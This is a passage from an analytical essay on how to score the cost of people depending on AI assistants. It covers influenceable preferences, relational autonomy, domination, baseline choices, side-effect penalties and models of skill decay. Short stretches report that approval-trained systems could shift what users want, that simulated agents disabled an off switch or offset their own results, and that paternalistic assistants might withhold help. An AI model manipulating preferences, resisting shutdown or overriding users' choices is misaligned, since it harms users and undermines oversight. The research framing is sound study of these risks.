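If dependence gets a low cost score whenever users approve of it, an assistant can lower its score by changing what users approve of. Frankfurt considers a willing addict whom someone else deliberately addicted, and concludes that both people may be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. That may be a reasonable view of responsibility, but a training rule based only on users' approval would reward an AI system for making people content with whatever it does to them.

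Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the problem a mathematical form. They extend the Markov decision process by adding the person's cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. Each cognitive state has its own reward function $R_\theta$. A designer who wants to add up rewards over $H$ steps,

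$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

must therefore decide which $\theta$ to use. The person's state at each moment, $\theta_t$, gives what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward. Their last state, $\theta_H$, gives final reward, and their first, $\theta_0$, gives initial reward.

In one example, an AI can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates further exposure at +100. Under real-time reward, the first exposure loses 100 and each later one gains 100, so converting him is the best policy over three or more steps. Under final reward, converting him is the best policy even if there is only one step, because the converted Bob scores every step.

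Carroll and colleagues argue that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people judge a reply after it has had its effect on them. Asking the tuner after three years whether they endorse the arrangement has the same weakness. An assistant trained on the tuner's answers could score well by rewriting every sentence the tuner typed until the tuner no longer wanted to write their own.

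Such influence need not be deliberate, and people may not notice it. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) cites an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, with help from a language model biased for or against it. They were more likely than a control group to argue the model's side, and to agree with it when asked for their own opinion afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it contradicted it. Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change in someone's values can be authentic only if the person could, at least in principle, become aware of it. By that condition, the tuner's endorsement is suspect if the assistant has gradually changed how they think letters to a sister should sound.

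If the tuner said on the first day, before the habit formed, that they wanted to keep writing to their sister, the assistant could not have shaped that answer. Relying on it amounts to using initial reward, which Carroll and colleagues show has its own problems. Charlie, a user of a therapy chatbot, starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, so a chatbot that follows his initial preferences keeps encouraging them. Derek wants above all to be a poet but hates the life once he has it. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there, which he later rates at −10 per step. The tuner might also change their mind for good reasons, such as arthritis. Asking again at intervals helps to catch such changes but may not guard against the AI's influence, because someone whose preference the AI has already changed may simply reaffirm the new one.

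Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and conclude that all of them either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. The most cautious lets the AI act only if every possible version of the person would prefer that to the AI doing nothing. Under this rule, the AI could handle invoices if the tuner was always glad to be rid of them, but it couldn't write to the sister if the tuner of three years ago would have objected. In Bob's case, the rule only allows the AI to do nothing.

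They also point out that the mathematics cannot determine which influence is legitimate. Bob's numbers could also describe a music course that gives someone a lasting love of opera they would once have paid to avoid, and few people would call that a harm. This is a reason to treat endorsement as evidence but not to train the assistant to maximise it. An assessor could record what users want at the start, ask again later, and investigate when the answers differ. The result should not affect the assistant's reward.

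### Relationships that support autonomy

So far the tuner has appeared as a lone individual inspecting their own desires. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, uses its title as the name for a family of accounts in which people develop and exercise autonomy through their relationships with others. A child learns to make decisions from people who take those decisions seriously. An adult may need a union, a carer or a good friend to act on what they value. Dependence can therefore be a condition of autonomy, and it would be misleading to compare the tuner with someone who manages entirely alone, because no one becomes autonomous that way. The test is whether the relationship strengthens or weakens the person's ability to direct their life.

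Mackenzie's later paper, "Three Dimensions of Autonomy" (2014), distinguishes self-determination, self-governance and self-authorization. Self-determination is the freedom and opportunity to make important choices. Self-governance is the skill to make choices that fit one's own values. Self-authorization is seeing oneself as entitled to make those choices, which depends on self-trust and on recognition from other people. If the tuner is dyslexic and could never have run a business without help with letters, the assistant has increased their self-determination. But they may have lost self-authorization if they no longer dare to overrule a draft they dislike.

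To measure these effects, a researcher would need to know what the tuner can do now that they couldn't do before, how often they change or reject drafts, and whether they trust their own sense of what to say. The researcher would also need to look at the tuner's contact with other people. The sister might hear from the tuner more often than before but feel that she is corresponding with a machine.

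Buijsman and colleagues examine self-governance within a single domain of skill. They divide it into competence, the ability to make informed judgements, and authenticity, having values that are really one's own. They accept that a loss of skill may not matter if, for example, a coder gets worse at writing code alone but produces better code with an assistant than they ever did without one. They worry more about people losing the ability to make decisions and to control their own values. For the tuner, this suggests that spelling and phrasing matter less than who decides whether a complaint deserves an apology.

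Buijsman and colleagues hold that competence also includes knowing when to doubt a tool. A radiologist who sees a patient fail to hold their breath during an MRI scan knows the image will be poor. AI systems rarely give such clear signs of failure. Buijsman and colleagues suggest warning users when a case is unlike the system's training data, but acknowledge that empirical evidence for such warnings is lacking. In *The role of digital literacy in maintaining autonomy in AI decision-support* (2025), they argue that the role designers give the AI remains crucial even when users have estimates of its uncertainty.

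They would prefer people to have their own tasks rather than correct an AI's work. In one breast cancer screening trial, a radiologist and an AI system read each scan independently, replacing the usual two radiologists, and patients went for further tests if either flagged a concern. Screening became more efficient and more sensitive, and the radiologist still practised the whole skill. The tuner might similarly write the difficult letters and leave the quotes to the assistant.

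Relational accounts also raise the problem of adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting to poor options. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The tuner may be content with the assistant partly because writing alone is now so unpleasant and leaving is so hard. This can happen without anyone manipulating them. Stoljar argues in her chapter of *Relational Autonomy* that preferences shaped by oppressive norms are not autonomous, even if the person holds them sincerely and has reflected on them.

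But if an assistant disregards what the tuner wants because the preference is adaptive, it is paternalistic. Dworkin's essay "Paternalism" (1972) defines paternalism roughly as interfering with someone's liberty for their own good. An assistant that refused to write to the sister would be replacing the tuner's judgement with its own on a private matter, even though it would not be coercing them. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to respect users' decisions about their own lives, and they count lecturing and secretly watered-down help as failures. It is also easy to abuse the charge that a preference is adaptive, since people can make it against any contentment they find strange. Some people really would rather tune pianos than write letters, and we don't usually think hiring a secretary harms anyone.

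Part of the disagreement comes from treating scoring a cost and deciding how to respond to it as one decision. An assessor can count a decline in the tuner's autonomy as a cost without letting the assistant withhold letters. The developer could instead make the blank page easier to find.

### Power that is never used

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, which makes the tuner's contentment largely irrelevant. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in the other's choices, meaning that nothing forces it to take the other's interests and opinions into account. Pettit's standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes. The slave is not free, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

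The tuner's provider could triple the price, close the account, or start adding advertisements to letters. If no law, contract or competitor would stop it, the tuner already bears an interaction cost by Pettit's standard, even if the provider never does any of these things and the tuner no longer minds. Pettit follows Isaiah Berlin in rejecting the idea that a prisoner can become free by losing the wish to leave, since otherwise people could free themselves just by adapting.

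Scoring individual replies would not detect this cost, because the letters could be flawless. An assessor would have to measure how long switching providers takes and what the tuner loses by switching. They would also need to know whether the tuner can export the records, how much notice the provider must give before changing its terms, and who would hear a complaint.

This kind of loss is separate from deskilling. If the tuner ran the same model on a computer at home, their writing would decline just as much, but no company could take the assistant away. A tuner who still wrote beautifully would be in the provider's power if all their customer records were on its servers. Buijsman and colleagues describe a related case among doctors. NarxCare, an AI system used in the United States, predicts whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted. Doctors who prescribe more than it recommends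 risk being labelled overprescribers and may lose their licences. A doctor can therefore keep their skill and clearly believe the system is wrong, but still be afraid to act on that belief.

This standard does not treat all complete dependence as domination, because regulation can limit a provider's power even when customers can't check it by leaving. Hardly anyone could manage without their electricity company, for example, but the company usually has to follow rules about prices and disconnection, so its customers can depend on it completely without being at its mercy.

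Making it easy to leave also helps show whether a user's preference is adaptive, without overriding their choice. Elster suggests that necessity has not shaped a person's wish to do something if they know they are free to do it or not. The provider could let the tuner export the records and try a rival for a month. If the tuner then stayed, their contentment would be better evidence that the arrangement suits them. Requiring this would restrict the provider but leave the tuner free to use the assistant for every letter, so the charge of paternalism is much weaker.

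The tuner could now move to another assistant but still could not comfortably manage without any, because that would take months of practice. A free choice between assistants is also little protection if they all have the same influence on how people write. And an assistant can be trained to keep records in open formats and answer honestly when someone asks how to leave, but it can't change its provider's contracts.

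### Dependence as an ordinary condition

Some philosophers object to starting from independence. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), Alasdair MacIntyre observes that people begin life unable to survive alone, often end it that way, and may fall ill or become disabled in between. They even learn to reason for themselves from parents, teachers and others who gave more than they could expect to get back. He concludes that people need both the virtues of independence and virtues of acknowledged dependence, including generosity in giving and grace in receiving.

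On this view, needing help with letters is neither shameful nor a cost in itself. The cost is damage to what MacIntyre calls networks of giving and receiving. The tuner's network includes the sister and the widow. An automatic quote takes nothing from anyone, but a letter of condolence is partly a gift of the writer's time and attention, and the widow received neither. A survey of contented users would miss her share of the cost, so an assessor would have to ask the people who receive the letters.

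MacIntyre still cares about independent reasoning. He thinks people need to learn to examine and answer for their own reasons for acting, and that those who bring up children should help them do so. The user's age therefore matters. An adult tuner who has written hundreds of apologies and then delegates the task has lost some fluency, but a fifteen-year-old who has never had to write one may not have learned to think about what they did wrong.

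Eva Kittay's *Love's Labor* (1999) is about people who cannot look after themselves and those who care for them, whom she calls dependency workers. Because care takes up their time and energy, carers come to depend on others for support, and Kittay argues that a just society owes them that support. A society that treats everyone as independent overlooks both groups. If the tuner were looking after a disabled child and the assistant spared them hours of writing letters to insurers, Kittay's account would be a reason to count the reliance as a benefit. We would measure whether the child's needs are met, how much rest the tuner gets, and whether the tuner can get help when they need it.

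MacIntyre and Kittay treat dependence as normal, but they are writing about relationships in which people have responsibilities to those who depend on them. A company might use their view to excuse any product that people cannot give up. Yet a provider that can close the tuner's account at a month's notice has not taken on that kind of responsibility, however caring the assistant's tone. Neither book is about AI, and it is uncertain how far their arguments extend to a commercial service. They do show that unassisted capacity is a poor measure for people who could never have managed unassisted. A cost that rose with every letter would be highest for a user with advanced motor neurone disease who writes only through the assistant, although that user may have the most to gain.

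## How the choice of baseline changes the cost

The user with advanced motor neurone disease would score close to zero on a writing test without the assistant, and would have done so even if the assistant had never existed. A low score is therefore a loss only when compared with a higher baseline, such as what the person could once do or would otherwise have learned to do.

A simple cost function makes the comparison explicit:

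$$C = w \cdot \max(0,\; B - H)$$

Here $H$ is the person's unassisted capacity, $B$ is the baseline on the same scale, and $w$ is a weight for how much the skill matters. The cost is zero for anyone at or above the baseline and grows in proportion to the shortfall for anyone below it. In the examples below, scores run from 0 to 1 and the weight is 1.

### Counting losses but not gains

The absolute difference, $|B - H|$, would penalise improvement as well as decline. If the baseline is a student's starting score of 0.30, a rise to 0.40 would have a cost of 0.10, the same as a fall to 0.20.

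The same choice comes up in research on side effects, which are unnecessary changes that an AI system makes while doing a task, such as breaking a vase on its way across a room. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, gave simulated agents a penalty for making the world differ from a baseline state. Their own measure counts only lost options:

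$$d(x; x') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(x'; s) - R(x; s),\; 0\big)$$

$R(x; s)$ is how easily the agent can get from the current state $x$ to another state $s$, and $x'$ is the baseline state. If we replace states with tasks, and reachability with how well someone does each task unaided, this becomes the one-sided cost averaged over tasks, so a gain on one task can't offset a loss on another.

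In one test, an agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it fell and broke. The baseline was the world in which the agent did nothing and the vase broke. Agents with a two-sided penalty lifted the vase off, collected the reward, and then put it back on the belt to restore the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. A tutoring system trained on $|B - H|$ could have a similar incentive to teach a lesson and then confuse the student.

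The two-sided penalty did better in a test with an off switch. When the baseline was doing nothing, agents with one-sided penalties disabled the switch and those with two-sided penalties left it alone. One reason to penalise increases in an AI system's power is that a system that gains options may be dangerous. That reason doesn't apply to a person who gets better at something.

The size of the loss matters too. One of the penalties that Krakovna and colleagues tested reached its maximum after any irreversible change, however small, so an agent that had to move a box had no reason to avoid pushing it into a corner, where it would be stuck permanently. A cost based on a yes-or-no diagnosis of dependence would have the same flaw, because losses after the diagnosis would not increase it.

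The one-sided formula can overstate cost because it counts unlucky scores without subtracting lucky ones. On a 100-question test where someone gets about half right, chance alone gives a standard error of 0.05. A person who has lost nothing will score below their true level about half the time, so even with a perfectly known baseline, their average measured cost would be about 0.02 (0.05 divided by $\sqrt{2\pi}$). Averaging several test scores before applying the formula reduces this error.

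### A worker with five baselines

Suppose a worker sorts imported goods into tariff categories for a customs broker. When the firm introduced an AI assistant, the worker scored 0.60 on a test taken without it. A year later, the score is 0.50. The firm estimates that the worker would have reached 0.70 after another year of working without AI, or 0.65 after a year with the next-best help, a searchable database of past rulings. The role now requires only 0.40, enough to notice gross errors and keep urgent shipments moving during an outage. On reflection, the worker would accept 0.45.

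| Baseline | $B$ | Cost | Within a budget of 0.12? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 0.60 | 0.10 | yes |
| Life without the AI | 0.70 | 0.20 | no |
| Next-best help | 0.65 | 0.15 | no |
| Capacity the role requires | 0.40 | 0 | yes |
| Level the worker endorses | 0.45 | 0 | yes |

The worker's ability is the same in every row. A company could truthfully report that its assistant stays within a budget of 0.12, even if a critic using a different baseline correctly finds that it goes well over.

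The result also depends on what is measured. With the assistant, the worker gets 0.90 of the shipments right, which is 0.20 more than if they had never used AI. The firm's customers may care only about that gain. But it is a gain in assisted output, so it doesn't cancel the 0.20 loss in what the worker can do unassisted.

The loss also differs from the drop in performance when the assistant fails. During an outage, the worker's accuracy would fall from 0.90 to 0.50, while the accuracy of someone who had kept up their practice would fall from about 0.90 to 0.70. Half of the worker's 0.40 drop therefore comes from the absence of a useful tool, and the other half from a change in the worker. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction and defines the lasting effect of using AI as the difference between a person's state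 after one history of use and their state after a specified alternative history, which may or may not involve AI.

### The starting state

Comparing people with their own earlier scores takes only one test before and one after, but it works badly for anyone who was supposed to be learning. For example, a student might rise from 0.30 to 0.40 over a course with an AI assistant but would have reached 0.70 without it. The cost is zero when measured from the student's starting score and 0.30 when measured against the score they would have reached without the AI. That 0.30 is larger than the worker's cost on any of the five baselines, although the student improved and the worker declined.

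*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a milder version of this. People solved logic puzzles alone, then with cheap AI help, expensive AI help or no AI, and then alone again. Performance was measured by reward rate, and the unassisted rate rose by an average of 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. All three groups improved on their own starting rates, but the cheap-help group gained 0.63 less than the group without AI. The evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10, one-sided test).

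Using the starting state as the baseline can also attribute changes to the AI that it didn't cause. If the customs worker had moved to a sales job, lack of practice might have lowered their score to 0.45 without any assistant. If they had an assistant and scored 0.50, they would be better off than without AI but would still have a starting-state cost of 0.10.

Training an assistant on such a cost could lead it to meddle. Krakovna and colleagues simulated a sushi restaurant in which a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. They penalised an agent for options lost relative to the starting state. Since eating the dish is irreversible, the agent took it off the belt, on the way to its own goal, to prevent the customer from eating it. Similarly, an assistant trained to keep people at their starting level might keep quizzing someone on tariffs after they had left the customs trade.

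Field studies that compare people before and after AI arrives have the same difficulty attributing change. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a dispute over a colonoscopy study in which experienced doctors, after using AI routinely, found fewer growths without it than they had before. The patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect how many growths there are to find, so the earlier detection rate may not have been a fair baseline.

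### Life without the AI

To avoid blaming the AI for changes that would have happened anyway, we can compare the person with how they would have fared without it. This follows the most widely accepted philosophical definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. An action harms someone if they would have been better off had it not occurred. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the definition into a formula:

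$$h = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{0,\; U_{\text{default}} - U_{\text{actual}}\}\big]$$

$U_{\text{actual}}$ is how well things went for the person, and $U_{\text{default}}$ is how well they would have gone under a specified default action. The expectation is over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. If we measure how well things went by unassisted capacity, this formula is the one-sided cost with a baseline we know only in probabilities.

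The measured cost can depend on whether we compare outcomes with the baseline person by person or only on average. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments. The first cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, so comparing survival rates can't distinguish them. But the first treatment kills nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10% of all patients, would have lived untreated. Comparing each patient's outcome with what would have happened without treatment, before averaging, counts those deaths as harm.

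The same could happen in a classroom. Suppose that without AI half the class would reach 0.60 and half 0.40, and that with AI everyone reaches 0.50. The average is 0.50 either way, so comparing averages gives a cost of zero. But half the students lost 0.10 each, so the average of the individual costs is 0.05 when gains count as zero cost.

Nobody can observe the same student both with and without the AI. Randomised trials estimate group averages, which are consistent with a range of individual effects. If 50% of patients survive without a treatment and 80% survive with it, the treatment could be killing anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Getting a single number requires a causal model of how the treatment affects different patients, which Richens and colleagues assume in their main results. For dependence, the average individual cost is at least the difference between group averages, and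 may be higher.

A fixed no-AI baseline can also reward withholding help, since an assistant that never answers has a cost of zero. Suppose the customs worker's loss of 0.20 grows in proportion to the share of shipments the assistant handles. To stay within a budget of 0.12, the assistant could handle only 60% of them. The worker would do the rest alone at 0.58, and overall accuracy would fall from 0.90 to about 0.77. If the worker and the firm need an unaided accuracy of only 0.40 in an outage, importers would bear the extra errors to preserve more skill than anyone involved wants.

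The trade-off may be less severe than this if some requests cause far more of the loss than others. Richens and colleagues studied doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, and found that a dose slightly below the most effective one gave up 2% of the benefit while avoiding 90% of the expected harm. An assistant might similarly preserve most of a skill by explaining only the shipments people learn the most from. Whether this would work depends on how people learn the task, which we can't infer from a drug trial.

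Experiments can change how an AI helps without removing it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that learners who received feedback on their own thinking while using an AI assistant scored close to the no-AI group on a later test without AI. That would bring the cost near zero, and the one-sided formula would then give designers no reason to help learners outperform the no-AI group. The study calls outperforming that group a further challenge, and the reward has to include it.

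*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) warns that penalties of this kind can favor inaction where ordinary actions change the world a great deal. A large penalty stops the agent from acting, and a small one allows serious side effects along with trivial ones. Penalizing lost learning may create the same problem, because almost any useful answer spares someone a little practice. Giving unimportant skills a weight near zero would help more than lowering the penalty on everything.

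### The next-best help

People without a particular assistant rarely go without help. They may ask a colleague, search a database or use a rival product. The next-best baseline compares how a person does with the assistant to how they would do with that alternative. It suits a buyer choosing between products, since a firm that will use some software anyway has little interest in how its workers would do without any.

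The right baseline can depend on what the provider owes the person. Richens and colleagues argue that no default action suits every question about harm. If a doctor fails to give the standard treatment, we compare the result with what the treatment would have achieved. For a passing stranger with no duty to the patient, the default is to do nothing, so a stranger who does nothing has failed to help but has caused no harm. A general chatbot that a student consults may be closer to the stranger. A product that a school buys as a tutor has taken on something like the doctor's duty, so its baseline should include competent tutoring. If good tutoring would have taken the student to 0.65, the cost is 0.25. If the student had no teacher and would have stayed at 0.30 without the AI, a no-AI baseline gives no cost and shows that the product did some good.

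This baseline has a serious flaw when the products in a market are alike. If two assistants each leave the customs worker at 0.50, each has a cost of zero compared with the other, even though both have a cost of 0.20 compared with life without AI. All the companies in an industry could lower their skill standards together without any company's score getting worse. The alternative used for comparison therefore has to be help that someone could reasonably have provided, rather than whatever competitors happen to sell.

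### Doing nothing at this step only

The comparison can also cover just one step. The baseline is then the capacity the person would have if everything up to now had happened as it did, but the AI did nothing this time. Alexander Turner and colleagues introduced this stepwise inaction baseline in the side-effects literature. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 tests, it removed the incentives both to take away the sushi and to put the vase back on the belt. It is also appealing because it doesn't count the effects of earlier replies against the current one.

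Small losses are its weak point. Over 250 working days, the customs worker fell 0.20 below where they would have been without AI, or 0.0008 per day. If the effects of separate days simply add up, a daily cost comes to 0.20 over the year, the same as under the no-AI baseline. But no practical test can detect a difference of 0.0008, so an assessor may decide to ignore small ones. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the cost on day $t$ becomes

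$$c_t = \max(0,\; B_t - H_t - \varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, every day's cost is zero, and so is the year's.

Losses that appear later can also go unpenalized. If an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole at the next step, and by the time it breaks, the agent can no longer save it. The baseline then includes the broken vase. Krakovna and colleagues dealt with this by predicting each action's later effects and including them in the penalty.

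Prediction did not solve every problem, and the same researchers later changed their recommendation. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The stepwise penalty applies once, when the agent opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. From then on, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to prevent it. Closing the door does lower the penalty if the comparison runs from the start of the task, so the researchers recommend that starting point.

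An assistant that writes a developer's whole first project is in a similar position. A stepwise cost includes the predicted loss of learning when the assistant writes the code, and explaining the code a week later does not reduce that cost. If the baseline is fixed at the start of the project, the explanation lowers the cost.

Explaining the code afterwards is also offsetting, but it is useful. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish useful from unwanted offsetting by the purpose of the task. The agent opened the door only to get to the shop, so it should undo the effects of opening it, but it should leave the vase off the belt because saving the vase was the task. If the customs worker gave up tariff codes for good because they hated them, an assistant that hands back every fifth shipment as practice is undoing what it was asked to do, like an agent that puts the vase back on the belt. Lindner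 and colleagues conclude that existing baselines either remove both kinds of offsetting or permit both, and they regard the problem as unsolved.

"Doing nothing" may not be harmless either. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a system driving a car on a motorway, which would probably crash if it stopped acting. Almost any action looks acceptable compared with a crash. Similarly, if an assistant's silence in the middle of a conversation would leave a distressed person in crisis, nearly any reply is better than the baseline, including one that makes the person more dependent. An ordinary, competent reply would be a more suitable baseline, though someone has to decide what that is.

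### The capacity the role requires

The baselines so far describe other ways things might have gone. A role requirement is instead a fixed level, based on what other people need the person to be able to do. The customs worker has to catch gross errors, which requires a score of 0.40. They score 0.50, so this baseline gives no cost, even though they would have been much better without AI.

Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues call a similar idea "governable dependence", meaning dependence that is visible and appropriate to the role, and that preserves or develops the human capacities the role still needs. They don't aim for maximum independence, because some functions are safe to delegate. But a person who has to supervise an AI, challenge its decisions or take over from it must remain able to do so, and formal authority isn't enough if they have lost the skill. They don't specify which capacities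 a given role needs, so someone still has to set the 0.40.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the same problem for organisations. A company may keep the legal right and the physical means to switch a system off, but find this harder over time because it has no workable alternative. The test is whether the company could reverse the delegation in practice. Retained expertise, independent fallback systems and rehearsed transitions make reversal easier. This capacity may belong to a team rather than an individual. Two customs workers at 0.80 might keep urgent shipments moving better than ten at 0.40, although all twelve meet the individual requirement. An assessor would have to run an outage drill to compare the two groups.

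A threshold can miss large losses. Richens and colleagues point out that someone who wins the lottery and then has half the money stolen has been harmed, even though they are still rich. Similarly, an expert who declines to the minimum for their current job has lost something, perhaps including the chance of a job elsewhere. The employer also controls the threshold. If the firm redesigns the work around the assistant and lowers the requirement to 0.20, the worker can lose another 0.30 and the measured cost will still be zero.

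Scoring against a role requirement can also penalise an assistant that has only helped. A trainee who arrives at 0.20 and reaches 0.35 with its help is still 0.05 below the requirement. That shortfall matters to the firm, which shouldn't leave the trainee in charge of an outage, but it isn't harm from the AI.

### The level the person endorses

If dependence is harmless when a person would accept it on reflection, the baseline can be the lowest score they would accept. For the customs worker this is 0.45, so the cost of a decline to 0.50 is zero. A colleague who took pride in knowing the tariff by heart might set the baseline at 0.65, which would make the cost of a 0.50 score 0.15.

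Like any standard based on approval, this one lets an assistant lower the cost by changing what the person accepts. If the worker had wanted to stay at 0.60 and the assistant persuaded them to accept 0.45, the cost would fall from 0.10 to zero.

One protection is to use as the baseline the level the person would have endorsed without the AI's influence. Carroll and colleagues similarly measure influence against how someone's preferences would have developed if the AI had taken no action. If the worker would have come to want 0.65 in that case, the cost is 0.15, regardless of what they say they want now.

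But this standard also disregards changes for the better. Suppose the student at 0.40 had no interest in the subject and would have been content with 0.30, but the assistant's explanations interested them and they now want to reach 0.70. They are 0.30 short of what they now want and could use better teaching, yet there is no shortfall when they are scored against what they would have wanted without the AI. Carroll and colleagues note that excluding the AI's influence from the standard means giving up on the AI helping people improve what they want. The standard is also difficult to apply, since it requires estimating what someone would have wanted without the AI.

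### When the baseline moves

A baseline measured once may soon be out of date. As long as the person stays below it, the change in cost between two dates is

$$C_2 - C_1 = w\,\big[(B_2 - B_1) - (H_2 - H_1)\big].$$

The cost can fall because the person has improved or because the baseline has dropped. If the firm's remaining workers without AI get less practice at difficult shipments and their score declines from 0.70 to 0.60, the customs worker's cost halves to 0.10 even though that worker's own score stays at 0.50.

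Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues found a movement of this kind when they reanalysed an experiment by Corbett and Tangen on correcting misconceptions about psychology. Some of the 375 participants had an AI conversation tailored to a false belief they held, and the others had a neutral one. Immediately afterwards, the tailored group's belief was 36.6 points lower than the neutral group's on a 100-point scale. Two months later the gap was 20.8 points. The tailored group's belief had risen by only 6.0 points, while the neutral group's had fallen by 9.8 points without any correction, which accounts for about 62% of the shrinkage. That share assumes that the people who dropped out resembled those who stayed, and it ranged from 39% to 64% under other assumptions. The change in the gap therefore exaggerates how much of the benefit wore off. The experiment concerned beliefs, not lost skills, but a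 study of dependence that reported only the gap between two groups could mislead in the same way.

Changes in jobs can move the baseline up as well as down. If the customs worker became responsible for checking the assistant's decisions, the role might require 0.65, and their cost would go from zero to 0.15 overnight. New tools change the next-best alternative. Life without AI becomes harder to estimate as fewer comparable people work without it, and as the colleagues and manuals they once relied on disappear. (How far ahead to look, and how much to discount later losses, are matters for the mathematical models.)

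*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) advises organisations to reassess patterns of reliance periodically as their AI systems change or expand. This would reveal a change in what a role requires. But if each review takes the person's current ability as the new starting state, it repeats the stepwise mistake over a longer period. Suppose the customs worker's score falls from 0.60 to 0.50, then 0.40, then 0.30 over three years. Each year's loss of 0.10 is within a budget of 0.12, so no review shows a breach. Keeping the original score alongside the updated one would show the total loss of 0.30.

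## Mathematical models of skill and reliance over time

The customs worker's score of 0.70 after a year without AI was an assumption. Predicting such a figure requires a model of how skill changes as people use AI. Three models from 2026 attempt this, and they differ in what drives reliance: the user's plan, feedback on how well the AI performs, or the AI's own messages. None of the papers fits its model to long-term records of real users, so the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. They show that the same decline in skill can be a gain or a loss, depending on when we judge it and how much weight we give to later years.

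### Skill that declines with use

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, consider a worker and a decision-maker, who may be the worker or a manager. The decision-maker chooses $u$, the share of the work that goes through AI. The worker's skill $S$ is what they produce without it. Output is

$$p = (1-u)\,S + (\alpha + \beta S - \gamma u)\,u.$$

The first term is the work that the person still does alone. The second is the work done with AI, where $\alpha$ is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, $\beta$ is how much the user's skill adds, and $\gamma$ reduces the value of further use, because the easiest tasks go to the AI first. Drafting reports from a template has a high $\alpha$ and a low $\beta$, since a senior partner gets little more out of the tool than a new associate. Advising clients on strategy has a low $\alpha$ and a high $\beta$. The same language model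 can therefore have different parameter values in different workflows.

Skill changes according to

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = \kappa\,\big[\bar{S}(1-u) - S\big].$$

Here $\bar{S}$ is the worker's full potential. Skill moves towards a level equal to that potential multiplied by the share of work the person still does unaided, at a speed set by $\kappa$. Someone who uses AI for half their work ends up at half their potential. If $\kappa$ is 0.3 per year, half of any gap closes in about 2.3 years, and skill recovers at the same speed if the person stops using AI.

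The decision-maker foresees all of this and chooses $u$ to maximise total future output, discounted at a rate $\rho$, so that output $t$ years ahead counts for $e^{-\rho t}$ of its value. The baseline is the same worker at full potential who never uses AI, whose total discounted output is $\bar{S}/\rho$.

Suppose the worker is a translator whose AI tool helps novices and veterans equally, so $\beta = 1$. Output then simplifies to $S + \alpha u - \gamma u^2$. Let $\alpha$, $\gamma$ and $\bar{S}$ be 1, $\kappa$ be 0.3 and the discount rate be 0.1.

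An extra unit of skill adds $1/(\rho + \kappa) = 2.5$ to discounted future output, because its effect fades at rate $\kappa$ and the decision-maker discounts it at rate $\rho$. Each unit of AI use slows skill growth by 0.3, which lowers discounted future output by 0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75. The immediate benefit of a little more use is $1 - 2u$, which equals this loss when $u$ is 0.125. The best plan is therefore to use AI for an eighth of the work, and the translator's skill gradually falls from 1 to 0.875.

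Output jumps from 1 to 1.11 when the translator adopts the tool. It then declines as the translator's skill declines, falls below 1 after just under seven years, and settles at 0.98. The no-AI baseline is worth 10. The path with AI is worth about 10.16 counted from the day of adoption, so adopting looks like the right decision, but it is worth only 9.84 counted from the point at which skill has settled.

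Caosun and Aral call this second result steady-state loss. With these numbers, it occurs when $\alpha$ is between 0.75 and 1.25. Below that range, the decision-maker doesn't adopt AI. Above it, the AI adds enough to make up for the lost skill.

Steady-state loss is measured in output, which can rise while unassisted capacity falls. If a better tool raised $\alpha$ to 1.5, the best plan would be to use it for 37.5% of the work. Skill would settle at 0.625, but long-run output would be 1.05, higher than without AI. A cost based on long-run output would drop to zero, while one based on unassisted capacity would triple from 0.125 to 0.375.

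### When to judge, and whose discount rate to use

The translator uses AI for an eighth of the work throughout the following table, and only the way of judging the result changes.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output at adoption | 1.11 | 1 |
| Output after three years | 1.04 | 1 |
| Output after ten years | 0.99 | 1 |
| Total from adoption, discounted at 10% a year | 10.16 | 10 |
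| Total from adoption, discounted at 3% a year | 33.19 | 33.33 |
| Total from the settled state, discounted at 10% a year | 9.84 | 10 |
| Unassisted skill in the long run | 0.875 | 1 |

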